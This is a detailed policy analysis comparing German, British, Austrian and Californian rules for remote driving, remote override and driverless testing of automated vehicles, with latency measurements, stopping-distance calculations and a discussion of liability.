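The StVFernLV limits total latency to 0.2 seconds. This covers the time from the camera recording an image to the screen displaying it, plus the time from the remote driver's input to the command reaching the vehicle's brakes or steering. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.67 metres in 0.2 seconds. For the shuttle in front of the cyclist, this would reduce the distance left for braking from nearly 17 metres to 15. Hard braking takes 7 metres, so a delay within the legal limit would not cause a collision if the remote driver reacted as quickly as a safety driver.

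If the delay exceeds the limit, the workstation must warn the driver and calculate a lower speed. The target is the speed at which the vehicle covers no more ground during the longer delay than it previously covered in 0.2 seconds:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 s ÷ measured latency

With a latency of 0.25 seconds, the system slows a vehicle from 30 km/h to 24 km/h, or from 80 km/h to 64 km/h. If the latency is still too high once the vehicle has reached the new speed, the system repeats the calculation from there. If the latency stays at 0.25 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h slows to 24 km/h, then to about 19 and 15 km/h, and continues to slow.

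This links speed to the quality of the connection, a link the British Code leaves to the developer's judgement. It has two weaknesses. The remote driver, not the vehicle, has to reduce the speed, using a picture that becomes more outdated as the delay grows. The calculation also holds constant only the distance covered during the delay, without accounting for how close the nearest cyclist is.

#### The workstation and the driver

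For cars and vans, the screens must show a forward view of at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically, with no more obstructions than a windscreen would have. Video headsets are also allowed. The remote driver must be able to hear sounds from around the vehicle, tell roughly where they come from, and feel brake pressure and steering resistance in the controls. The driver must not be able to switch the sound off. These rules give the remote driver some of what a safety driver perceives directly, although the workstation can only reproduce what cameras and microphones pick up.

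Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the relevant licence for three years without interruption and be employed by the keeper. They must meet the medical standards for passenger transport and take an alcohol test before each shift. Their training covers latency, video errors and the nausea that screens can cause. They may drive only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h. Both they and the equipment must be in Germany.

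The workstation has to monitor the remote driver continuously. The vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition if the driver leaves the seat, or if the driver stops paying attention and does not respond to a warning. The German test rule for automated functions does not require comparable monitoring of the person on site, although inattention is at least as much of a problem in the vehicle.

#### If the link fails

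The vehicle must detect by itself that it has lost an essential data connection and then reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. Unauthorised access to the radio link must trigger the same response. The StVFernLV expressly permits simpler driving functions for this purpose, so the vehicle need not be an automated vehicle in the legal sense. The Land authority must check the manoeuvre under real conditions in the approved area.

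The vehicle must also have a separate automatic emergency brake, and manufacturers may not use the system that brings about the minimal risk condition in its place. The remote driver and any passengers each have an emergency stop button. If the vehicle has a driver's seat meant to allow someone to take over, using the controls there must switch off the remote equipment, so a driver in the vehicle can override the remote driver.

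#### Who is liable

Under § 3(2) of the StVFernLV, a person driving remotely is legally the vehicle's driver while they control it or are required to control it. Someone who walks away from the workstation while the vehicle is moving is therefore still its driver. The general rules of the StVG apply. The keeper is liable for injury and damage regardless of fault, and the driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. The keeper's motor insurance must also cover the remote driver's liability.

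Remote drivers may struggle to show this if the equipment contributed to the accident. GDV, the German insurers' association, warned that drivers could be held responsible for a badly designed interface, and proposed established ergonomic standards as minimum requirements. The ordinance partly protects drivers by requiring the keeper to store latency data for the whole journey and to release data to people with legal claims. A driver who braked late because the video was delayed can use these records as evidence, but they will not show that a confusing screen layout hid a cyclist.

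The definition of the driver fits someone who is already steering, but it is less clear how it would apply to a person who watches an automated system and fails to notice that they should take over. That person is not controlling the vehicle and may not know that they are required to. The British Code is clearer because it makes the safety driver or operator responsible for safe operation in both manual and automated mode.

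### What the industry objected to

In its statement on the draft, the car industry association VDA welcomed remote driving as a technology in its own right that complements conventional and autonomous driving. However, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, the association opposed rules that prescribe particular technologies and wanted looser requirements for remote drivers. It also asked for type approval instead of approval for each vehicle, separate approval of workstations, clearer practical guidance and more vehicle classes.

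The ministry accepted little of this. The final StVFernLV still requires approval for each vehicle, though a keeper can submit one application for several identical ones. The KBA still assesses the workstation together with the vehicle, and the ordinance still covers only passenger and goods vehicles. The requirements for drivers are slightly looser than in the November 2024 draft. For example, drivers must take an alcohol test before each shift rather than before each journey. They also only have to participate in the training, whereas the draft required proof at the end that they could drive safely, but the keeper must regularly check their competence.

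Separate approval of workstations would save money for a company with many vehicles. But the latency limit applies to the whole chain from camera to screen and from pedal to brake, so a workstation that works well with one vehicle may be too slow with another. A type approval for a fixed combination of vehicle and workstation would avoid this problem and be easier to justify.

The digital association Bitkom (2024) also called for type approval. It asked the ministry to clarify traffic rules that depend on a driver being able to get out, for instance to put up a warning triangle or secure a load. The StVFernLV instead requires the safety concept to set out how the keeper will comply with such rules. In its own entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, the freight forwarders' association DSLV criticised excessive bureaucracy that it said would probably prevent its members from using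 remote driving at all. These objections are mostly about cost and practicality, and they do not show that the 0.2-second limit or the monitoring of drivers is unnecessary for safety.

### Why Germany allows remote driving but not remote override

The rules differ most clearly in where the person may be and in whether they contain figures that an authority can check.

| Rules | Where the person may be | What the person must be able to do | Speed limit for this arrangement | Latency limit |
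|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Code, public roads | In the vehicle or at a distance | Override | None specified | None specified |
| British Code, other public places | In the vehicle or at a distance | Emergency stop at least | 15 mph (24 km/h) | None specified |
| Austrian ordinance, three exceptions | Close to the vehicle | Deactivate, and in two of the three intervene in the steering | 10 km/h | None specified |
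| German test rule (AFGBV) | At the vehicle | Override | None in § 16 | None |
| German remote driving ordinance (StVFernLV) | At a fixed workstation in Germany | Drive continuously | 80 km/h | 0.2 seconds, above that a lower speed |

In its draft of the StVFernLV, BMDV explained that it could not use the AFGBV for remote driving because that ordinance assumes a Level 4 system does the driving, whereas a remotely driven vehicle has a human driver, much like an ordinary car. This explains why the ministry wrote a separate ordinance, but not why someone in a control room may drive a van at 80 km/h while nobody there may take over a test shuttle at 30 km/h.

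The StVFernLV also weakens the best argument for excluding remote override, which is that a remote person could give a wrong steering command. Remote driving carries the same danger, often with nobody on board to intervene, and the ministry evidently considered it acceptable under strict conditions. A ban on remote override in tests therefore needs a reason that does not apply equally to remote driving.

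One such reason is that the human's task is different. A remote driver is already steering, knows the vehicle's speed and has been following the traffic. Someone who supervises an automated vehicle from a distance must first notice that the software is making a mistake, then decide to act and start driving. The cyclist's safety depends much less on the 0.2 seconds of permitted delay than on whether the supervisor notices the problem on a screen within the first second. The StVFernLV's conditions for the link do not help the supervisor notice it, though its attention monitoring might.

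The other reason is that the link can fail. A vehicle approved for remote driving must have a working fallback for a lost connection, and the authority checks this fallback on the actual route. A test vehicle may have no dependable fallback, so if it relied on a remote override and lost its connection, the experimental software would still be driving with nobody able to correct it.

Both reasons justify additional conditions for remote override, but neither clearly justifies excluding it in every test. A regulator could require a simple, separately engineered mechanism that stops the vehicle if the connection is lost, as the StVFernLV does, without requiring the whole automated system to be reliable. It could also adopt the latency limit, the attention monitoring and the rule of one vehicle per person. It is harder to ensure by regulation that a supervisor notices errors quickly enough, because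 that depends on how well people perform at a screen.

### Can one vehicle use both regimes?

Companies have an interest in combining automated and remote driving. A vehicle could drive itself on an easy stretch and hand over to a remote driver at a difficult junction. Plattform Shared Mobility, an association of shared transport providers, called for rules that let several driving modes work together, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages (2024). The ministry's draft gives a similar example, in which an autonomous vehicle reaches the limit of its operating area and continues under the control of a remote driver.

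Neither ordinance expressly prohibits the same vehicle from holding both a test permit and an operating licence for remote driving. But § 1(3) of the StVFernLV leaves §§ 1a to 1k of the StVG unaffected, including the test rule in § 1i. The remote-driving licence therefore neither replaces the on-site Technical Supervision nor satisfies the AFGBV's requirement for an on-site override. Most plausibly, a developer may use the two regimes one after the other. Someone must then be at the vehicle while the experimental software drives, but the vehicle may be empty while a remote driver steers it under the StVFernLV.

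Even this would be cumbersome. A vehicle for remote driving must comply with the ordinary construction rules, but test vehicles often need a KBA exemption from those rules. The keeper must also report every change to the overall system and wait for the KBA's consent before using the vehicle on public roads again. This suits a finished delivery van better than a prototype whose software changes every week. Registration also restricts the vehicle to the area approved for remote driving.

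An emergency takeover would be harder still to fit into these rules. Before taking over, a remote driver must have logged in, confirmed their readiness and passed the workstation's fitness check, and the system must have completed its diagnosis without a safety-relevant fault. These steps would not delay the response to the cyclist if they could all be completed at the start of a shift, but confirming readiness at each takeover would use up part of the three seconds. The StVFernLV does not specify which it requires, probably because it was written for planned handovers and not for emergencies caused by the vehicle's own software.

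## The case for testing with no one able to override

An override, whether from inside a shuttle or from a control room, ends the test at its most informative moment. If a safety driver brakes for a cyclist, the developer learns that she thought braking was necessary, but not whether the software would have corrected its prediction of the cyclist's movement half a second later. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data in a simulation, but the answer depends on how well the simulation reproduces the behavior of the software and the cyclist.

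Supporters of driverless tests conclude that anyone who wants to operate a vehicle without a human must at some point test it without one. The last thing to prove is that the vehicle's own fallback works when nobody can take over. During such a test, people can only deactivate the vehicle or assist it from a distance.

The fallback does not start when the software misjudges a cyclist without detecting the error. A developer who wants to remove the safety driver therefore has to show both that the vehicle stops safely when it detects a problem and that it very rarely fails to detect one.

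### Bitkom's proposal for Germany

In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026), the association Bitkom asks the German government to expressly permit driverless tests, meaning drives with neither a driver nor the Technical Supervision permanently on site. It also wants developers to be able to carry passengers on these drives.

It would introduce these tests in two steps. At first, a developer could run them once the KBA has granted the vehicle's operating permit (Betriebserlaubnis), while the approval of the operating area is still pending. In the medium term, the ordinary test permit would also cover driverless tests, but only for a clearly defined "closed user group". German law does not define this term, but according to Bitkom, authorities already tend to treat test passengers as a group the developer has selected beforehand.

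The two steps differ greatly in risk. Before granting an operating permit, the KBA examines whether the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Once the vehicle has that permit, only its suitability for these particular streets still needs approval. A vehicle with only a test permit may have no dependable fallback.

Bitkom argues that driverless tests would help developers evaluate the vehicle's stability and driving style. This is the weakest of its several reasons, because a safety driver who keeps her hands off the wheel does not change how smoothly the shuttle brakes. Bitkom also argues that the passenger experience is fundamentally different when no supervisor is on board. That is plausible, since a passenger who feels ill or cannot close the door would turn to a supervisor if one were there.

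The association also wants to validate system architecture, operating processes and safety cases under real conditions without opening a regular service. This argument is stronger, because a safety driver can hide weaknesses in the organisation behind the vehicle. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis run by the American company Waymo stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights while they waited for human confirmation, according to SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026). With safety drivers on board, the cars could have driven on, and Waymo might have learned much less about its confirmation process.

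In a separate proposal, Bitkom asks for tests with passengers who have not registered in advance, subject to extra conditions on information, monitoring and official oversight. It argues that registration deters many people, so developers do not encounter the full range of difficult situations with customers. If the ministry also allowed unregistered passengers in driverless tests, the closed user group would no longer limit who is exposed to the risk on board.

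Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies in the digital economy, and those that develop or operate automated vehicles would benefit from cheaper tests and an earlier start. Its paper presents the reforms as a way to keep Germany competitive. It explains why driverless tests would be useful, but not how an authority could tell that they are safe enough, and it specifies no mileage, speed limit or failure rate that a vehicle would have to meet before the safety driver gets out.

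Bitkom's proposal is also legally incomplete. It addresses the clause in § 16 of the AFGBV that requires the Technical Supervision to be on site, but neither the on-site override in the same section nor § 1i of the StVG. The government would have to change all three provisions or create an exemption from them.

### Has Germany allowed a driverless test?

The KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that it had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions by 27 April 2026. This figure counts vehicles, not permits, and does not show what each permit requires. But the KBA has no power to waive the on-site rule, so every permit it issues under § 16 must require a person at the vehicle. Bitkom likewise says that testing still effectively depends on the constant physical presence of a responsible person.

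The KBA also said that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit for Level 4, so Bitkom's initial step would not have helped any developer at the time. This could change, because Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were aiming to put Level 4 robotaxis into service for business customers in Germany in 2026.

In July 2026, the developer Momenta received a Level 4 test permit for all of Germany, according to the news list in AEEmobility's *Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA)*. The permit covers a far larger area than a typical shuttle trial, but it cannot exempt Momenta from the on-site rule.

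In their May 2026 survey, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages counted around 15 trials with buses and shuttles and described no test without a person on site. A driverless test since then would have needed a special exception from the transport ministry under § 1j of the StVG. It is unclear whether the ministry has granted one.

### California's three permits

California lets companies remove the driver in stages, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment, which means operation outside a test programme. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) announced the adoption of the current rules on 28 April 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later.

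These rules are strict by American standards. In FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, the transport lawyer Ariel Wolf described the sequence as "crawl, walk, run" and contrasted it with the less detailed testing rules of at least 26 other states.

| Permit | Who must be in the driver's seat | Test miles needed first: cars | Test miles needed first: heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
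| Testing with a driver | Test driver | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Deployment without a driver | Nobody | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the conditions for both test permits. The test driver is a safety driver and must sit in the driver's seat. Before going onto public roads, the company must test the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble its intended surroundings as closely as practicable. It must also describe its safety case to the DMV, which may consult outside experts, whereas British developers assess their own safety cases.

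To apply for driverless testing, a company needs 50,000 miles (80,000 km) of automated driving with a test driver, spread across the conditions in which it wants to test without one. For vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph (32 to 40 km/h), 10,000 miles are enough. The company must also report the collisions, braking events and system failures of the previous year and certify that the system meets Level 4 or 5.

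It must also explain how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it comes to a controlled stop if the automated driving system can no longer do that itself. The second requirement partly addresses the concern that the fallback depends on the same software that drives the vehicle. Members of the public may ride along during tests, but the company may not charge them or receive other compensation for the ride.

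A company with a driverless permit must still keep its permit for tests with a driver. It must also complete another 25,000 miles with a test driver (10,000 for the slow vehicles) before it can apply to extend the driverless tests to a new area, another type of road, different hours or a new vehicle model, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h).

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then requires a further 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless permit. The company must again submit a safety case, along with its mileage, collisions, braking events and any cases where a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue by itself. Tests with a driver can hardly supply evidence of such cases, because the driver would usually move the vehicle.

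Heavy vehicles, from 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes), must complete 500,000 miles in each test phase, ten times the requirement for lighter vehicles. At least 100,000 of those miles must be driven in California, and the rest may come from other states. The DMV issued the first truck test permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). California had previously banned automated operation of such vehicles, so neither company could yet have driven the California miles required for driverless testing, and their trucks must still carry a test driver.

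However, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued the DMV days earlier over the new rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

California's DMV can also reverse a stage of testing. If an incident does not justify suspending the permit, the DMV may reduce the fleet, area or hours, or again require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle under certain conditions. It can impose these restrictions immediately if the tests pose an imminent hazard.

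### What remote staff may do

California separates remote drivers from remote assistants much as the Law Commission does. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time from outside the driver's seat. A remote assistant may give advice, set revised goals or tasks for the vehicle, or alert it that it needs to enter a minimal risk condition, but may not drive.

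Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. The vehicle can therefore stop in the traffic lane, whereas under German law deactivation sends it to the safest possible place. Both must also follow the instructions of police officers and firefighters.

Remote drivers need a personal permit from the DMV, a largely clean driving record, and at least three years of holding a licence for the type of vehicle. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. The company decides how many assistants must be available at a given time and explains its method to the DMV.

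A driverless test permit does not require a company to employ a remote driver, so a company that uses only assistants can test a vehicle that nobody can override. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and the data link over a redundant network, but this does not necessarily include watching the road ahead. If our shuttle drove towards the cyclist under such a permit, the control room might show a healthy vehicle with a good connection until the collision.

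Since 1 July 2026, applicants for driverless tests with vehicles below the heavy class have also had to certify that emergency services can reach a competent person within 30 seconds. Within two minutes of an emergency message, they must direct their fleet to leave or avoid the area concerned. These duties help to move vehicles that are in the way, but do little to prevent a collision with a cyclist three seconds ahead.

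### The first driverless kilometre

Those who want an on-site override can reply that a human is ready to intervene throughout the preparatory driving. On the first driverless kilometre, nobody can correct an error that the software does not notice. A wrong prediction about a cyclist that led only to hard braking the day before may now injure the cyclist.

The required mileage only partly answers this. Suppose a vehicle makes one dangerous, unnoticed error every 50,000 miles on average, at random. It has a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Even a vehicle that averages one such error every 17,000 miles (27,000 km) has a 5% chance of doing so. Completing 50,000 miles without an error therefore rules out, with the usual 95% confidence, only error rates higher than one per 17,000 miles.

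A fleet of ten shuttles averaging 20 km/h for 40 hours a week covers 27,000 km in less than four weeks. A developer could meet the requirement with a perfect record and, with some bad luck, still have a fleet that endangers someone every month. California does not require even a perfect record. It sets no maximum number of failures and leaves the judgement to the DMV.

The reports may also omit the errors that matter most here. If a test driver gently brakes for the cyclist in time, there is no collision, perhaps no reportable braking event, and arguably no malfunction, since the system worked as designed but predicted wrongly. The DMV can request more information, but it has to know what to ask for. Requiring a report of every safety-relevant override, with an analysis of what would have happened without it, would be more informative than another few thousand miles of testing.

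Developers can answer that mileage is only part of their evidence. The safety case California requires must also cover the safety of the intended function, meaning the dangers that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges a situation. Engineers can stage the cyclist's approach hundreds of times on a closed track. They can also disconnect a sensor or the data link while a test driver is on board and let the vehicle stop by itself. Developers then have evidence of how the fallback performs before they remove the driver, though rare errors in ordinary traffic remain hard to measure.

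A better counter-reply is that if driverless tests stay illegal, the first driverless kilometre will still take place, but in regular service. In Germany, a developer could move directly from constant on-site monitoring to occasional remote supervision. An intermediate stage of driverless testing would allow a lower speed, a smaller area and closer observation than a commercial service is likely to accept.

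Some of these limits protect other road users as well as passengers. At 15 km/h instead of 30, the shuttle would take six seconds to reach the cyclist's path, giving the software twice as long to correct its prediction. Under hard braking it would stop in less than 2 metres instead of 7, and a collision at full speed would involve a quarter of the energy. A developer can also choose a route with few cyclists, or begin with one vehicle instead of ten. Restricting passengers to a closed group protects only people on board, most of whom have agreed to take part. It does not protect the cyclist, who has not agreed, so it is a poor substitute for limits on speed and area.

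The argument is therefore fairly convincing for Bitkom's initial step, in which the KBA has already approved the vehicle's fallback. It is much weaker for prototypes with an ordinary test permit, unless Germany adds its own threshold for removing the driver. California's mileage rule is a possible starting point, but 50,000 miles is not enough reassurance by itself.

### Who is responsible when no human can drive

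After a crash in a test with a safety driver, a court can ask whether the driver should have braked. If nobody could override the vehicle, the court has to base responsibility on other decisions, such as whether to put it on the road or how to maintain it, supervise it or design its software.

In Germany, the vehicle keeper's no-fault liability would also cover driverless tests. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a failure of the automation does not normally release the keeper from this liability. For damage caused by automated driving functions, the liability limit for personal injury is 10 million euros, twice the usual amount. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without first proving a software error.

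Unlike a driver, the Technical Supervision is not presumed to be at fault and is liable only for negligently breaching their own duties. Someone who could only stop the shuttle and received no warning about the cyclist would rarely be to blame for the collision. A driverless test would need a clear rule on how closely this person must watch, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a late stop command was negligent.

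The manufacturer is liable for defects, but insurers trying to recover their costs often struggle to prove a defect, partly because they have limited access to the vehicle's data. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and makes proof easier in technically complex cases. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026. In many tests the developer is likely to be both keeper and manufacturer, so victims would not face a dispute over which company has to pay.

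For commercial services, Bitkom wants the fleet operator to carry the main responsibility for operation, separate from the manufacturer's liability for the product. It also wants companies, not only individuals, to be able to act as the Technical Supervision, with employees carrying out the duties. This would suit driverless tests, where a crash is more likely to result from the company's poor preparation than from one employee's slow reaction. But the company should still have to name the person on duty for each vehicle, or a stop command might never be sent because two colleagues each expected the other to send it.

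California already directs its sanctions at the company. The DMV defines a "driver" as someone who controls the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode, so a vehicle in autonomous mode has no driver. A company must be able to pay $5 million in judgments before it may test. Traffic enforcement took longer to adapt. According to SFist, a police officer in San Bruno could not ticket a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn in 2025 because it had no driver.

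Since 1 July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). FreightWaves gives a deadline of 24 hours for cases that endanger others. The notice carries no fine, but repeated or serious violations can cost the company its permit. Moon reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (October 2026) that the state will also penalise companies whose vehicles obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

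## Can a remote person see and act in time?

Whether a remote override protects the cyclist depends on time. The shuttle, 25 metres away at 30 km/h, has three seconds before it reaches her path. The operator's reaction uses about one of them, and hard braking needs the distance covered in another 0.8. That leaves nearly 1.2 seconds for all the delays that come with being somewhere else:

margin for delay = distance ÷ speed − reaction time − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

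If the cameras, computers, network and brakes together add less delay than this, the shuttle stops before it reaches her. If she had appeared only 15 metres ahead, there would be no margin, and even a safety driver would narrowly fail to stop in time.

### Where half a second goes

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay of both the video and the operator's commands on a prototype car in Luxembourg over commercial mobile networks.

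The researchers attached motion sensors to the steering wheels in the control station and in the car. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen detected when the light appeared there. Two small computers with GPS-synchronised clocks recorded the times, with an average error of about 4 milliseconds (ms).

The median total was 498 ms on 5G and 516 ms on 4G. The 5G average breaks down as follows:

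| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the picture and passes it on | about 120 ms |
| Vehicle computer prepares and compresses it | 39 ms |
| Picture travels over the mobile network | 15 ms |
| Control-station computer processes it | 10 ms |
| Screen displays it | 8 ms |
| *Operator perceives, decides and moves the wheel* | *not included* |
| Controls register the movement | 5 ms |
| Computers at both ends process the command | 20 ms |
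| Command travels over the mobile network | 10 ms |
| Steering carries it out | about 270 ms |

The values for the camera and the steering are the least certain, because Provost and colleagues could not measure them directly and calculated them by subtracting the other steps from the total. The network accounts for only about 25 ms, so a better camera and a faster steering motor would help this car far more than a newer mobile standard. But the video stream was small, at about 1.4 megabits per second, and a sharper picture would take longer to send.

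The steering motor accounts for 270 ms of the half-second delay. A safety driver on board would also have to wait that long if they used a joystick connected to the same motor. Remote control adds the remaining 229 ms or so, slightly more than the 0.2 seconds that the StVFernLV allows before the remote driver must slow down.

Other prototypes have similar video delays. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a camera-to-screen delay of mostly 150 to 160 ms in MASA, a test area in Modena, Italy, and adds 18 to 20 ms for a 5G connection. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average video delay of 202 ms, with peaks above 300 ms, in an earlier experiment on the Luxembourg car.

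The measuring method can affect the measured latency as much as the equipment does. The Luxembourg group measured a command delay of just over 300 ms, but had earlier obtained nearly 800 ms with an older sensor that responded only when the steering wheel passed a fixed point. A legal latency limit therefore needs to specify how latency is measured.

### Bad seconds on the mobile network

The Luxembourg car was parked during the measurements because cables connected the sensors to the computers. Driving makes the network connection much less predictable. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) sent recorded camera footage over live 5G networks from a car that drove about 70 laps in Minneapolis over roughly six months.

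Commands sent to the car had a median delay of only 17 ms. Video is harder to send quickly because it travels from the car to the network, and mobile networks reserve most of their capacity for downloads. When the car sent uncompressed footage from a single front camera, 8.7% of the frames spent more than half a second in the network.

Compression helped a great deal. With a modern video format, only about 0.5% of pictures took longer than 100 ms to reach the control station and be ready for display. This excludes the delay from the camera and screen, which together took nearly 130 ms in Luxembourg.

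Half a per cent adds up to about 18 seconds per hour. These late pictures matter mainly because they tend to come in clusters, as a picture that cannot leave the car holds up the ones behind it. In one run with three cameras, the network delay rose from 0.1 seconds to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 33 metres in 4 seconds, so it would have passed the cyclist's path before she appeared on the operator's screen.

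Many of the delays occurred while the car switched from one radio cell to another. During these handovers, the average network delay per picture rose from 48 to 89 ms. When the car turned corners, it sometimes switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, which made the delay worse. This is a problem for a remote operator because junctions are also where a shuttle is most likely to encounter a cyclist coming from the side.

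The network thus adds little to the average delay but causes many of the longest delays. A developer who reports only an average of 200 ms omits these delays, which matter most for an emergency override.

### What 0.3 seconds costs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If an on-site driver takes one second to react, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops after 27.7 metres. With a remote driver who reacts equally fast but has an extra delay of 0.3 seconds, it stops after 31.8 metres, about 4 metres further on.

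If there is an obstacle 27.7 metres away, the on-site driver stops right in front of it. The remote driver hits it at about 27 km/h:

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × speed × delay) = √(2 × 7 × 13.9 × 0.3) ≈ 7.6 m/s

At 50 km/h, this formula works for delays of up to about one second. If the delay is longer, the car hits the obstacle before the brakes engage.

The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a delay of 0.5 seconds. In each case, the obstacle is exactly where the on-site driver would stop.

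| Speed | On-site stopping distance | Extra distance with 0.3 s delay | Impact speed with 0.3 s delay | Impact speed with 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 13.3 m | 2.5 m | 21 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 27.7 m | 4.2 m | 27 km/h | 35 km/h |

At walking speed, the collision happens before the remote driver can brake. But the impact has only about a thirtieth of the energy of the one at 27 km/h, and an extra 40 centimetres of clearance would have prevented it. A low speed limit therefore makes the remote driver's delay much less dangerous.

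These examples place the obstacle at the distance where delay makes the most difference. If it were much closer, neither driver could stop in time, and if it were more than 31.8 metres away, both could. The cyclist in front of the shuttle is far enough away that the shuttle could stop in time even with a half-second delay, provided that the operator is watching and the connection is working normally.

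### How people drive with a delay

A delay can also make someone drive worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steered a mobile robot under six delay conditions. As the delay increased, they drove more slowly and less accurately. The first statistically significant drop in speed came between 200 and 300 ms.

The experiment was small (ten participants, judging from the published statistics) and used a robot rather than a car in traffic. Participants coped by slowing down until they felt in control. A remote driver might do the same when manoeuvring around a parked lorry, but an operator who takes control three seconds before a collision has no time to find a comfortable speed.

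Published thresholds for acceptable delay vary widely. Provost and colleagues cite a study of multiplayer computer games by Pantel and Wolf (2002), in which performance began to suffer at 100 ms and became unacceptable above 500 ms. They also cite Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), who wrote about remotely operated robots and recommended a maximum of 170 ms. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on American companies' remote staff, cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) to suggest that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous.

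A changing delay is probably harder to handle than a constant one. With a constant delay, a driver can learn to turn the wheel slightly early. If the delay suddenly grows from 0.2 seconds to 1 second, the driver may think the vehicle hasn't responded and turn the wheel further, and then both movements take effect. Fezeu and colleagues expect increasingly delayed video to cause confusion and slow reactions, but they measured the video and the network without anyone driving remotely, so the effect on drivers is their inference.

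A narrow field of view can delay the operator just as latency does. If a narrow front view shows the cyclist half a second later than a windscreen would, the operator loses half a second that latency measurements don't include. Side cameras solve this problem but send more data over the connection. In Minneapolis, the share of pictures that took longer than 100 ms rose from about 0.5% with one compressed camera feed to 13% with three. A streaming system that adapts picture quality to the network kept this share to 3.6% with three cameras, but took about 10 seconds to react to a sudden loss of capacity. Regulators who require a wide view should therefore test latency with all the cameras switched on.

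### Watching all the time or coming when called

The one-second reaction time assumes that the operator is already watching the road, but in many commercial services nobody is. In February and March 2026, American companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops automated trucks, replied that its specialists provide support when a truck requests it. Waymo wrote that its staff do not continuously monitor vehicles. About 70 of them are on duty at a time for a fleet of more than 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. In Tesla's robotaxi service, remote operators wait for requests in a queue and cannot connect to a vehicle at will.

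Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that a vehicle needing help typically notifies the operator while it is already carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The operator then connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state, usually at a standstill. This procedure cannot help the cyclist, because the software would not request help.

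Even if the software did call for help, the operator would first have to understand the scene. Research on drivers inside the car illustrates the problem. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of such studies, defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first conscious input. But that input does not prove that the driver has understood the situation. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) points to evidence that drivers need additional time after taking over to perceive everything relevant.

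A remote operator who has just connected is likely to need longer still. They have not seen the last few hundred metres of road, did not feel the vehicle slow down and may not know which street they are looking at. Public figures on how long this takes are vague. Waymo says the average time between a vehicle's request and the arrival of advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission, and that the vehicle usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives. Waymo does not intend these requests to help avoid collisions. If an operator needs 5 seconds, a shuttle at 30 km/h travels 42 metres in that time.

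A quick answer can also be wrong. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office raised the possibility that the assistant had seen an outdated picture. The assistant could also have misread a current picture, which a faster connection would not prevent.

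Remote staff who respond only when called therefore cannot provide an emergency override, however good their connection is. A rule that allows remote override in place of a safety driver has to require an operator who watches one vehicle continuously.

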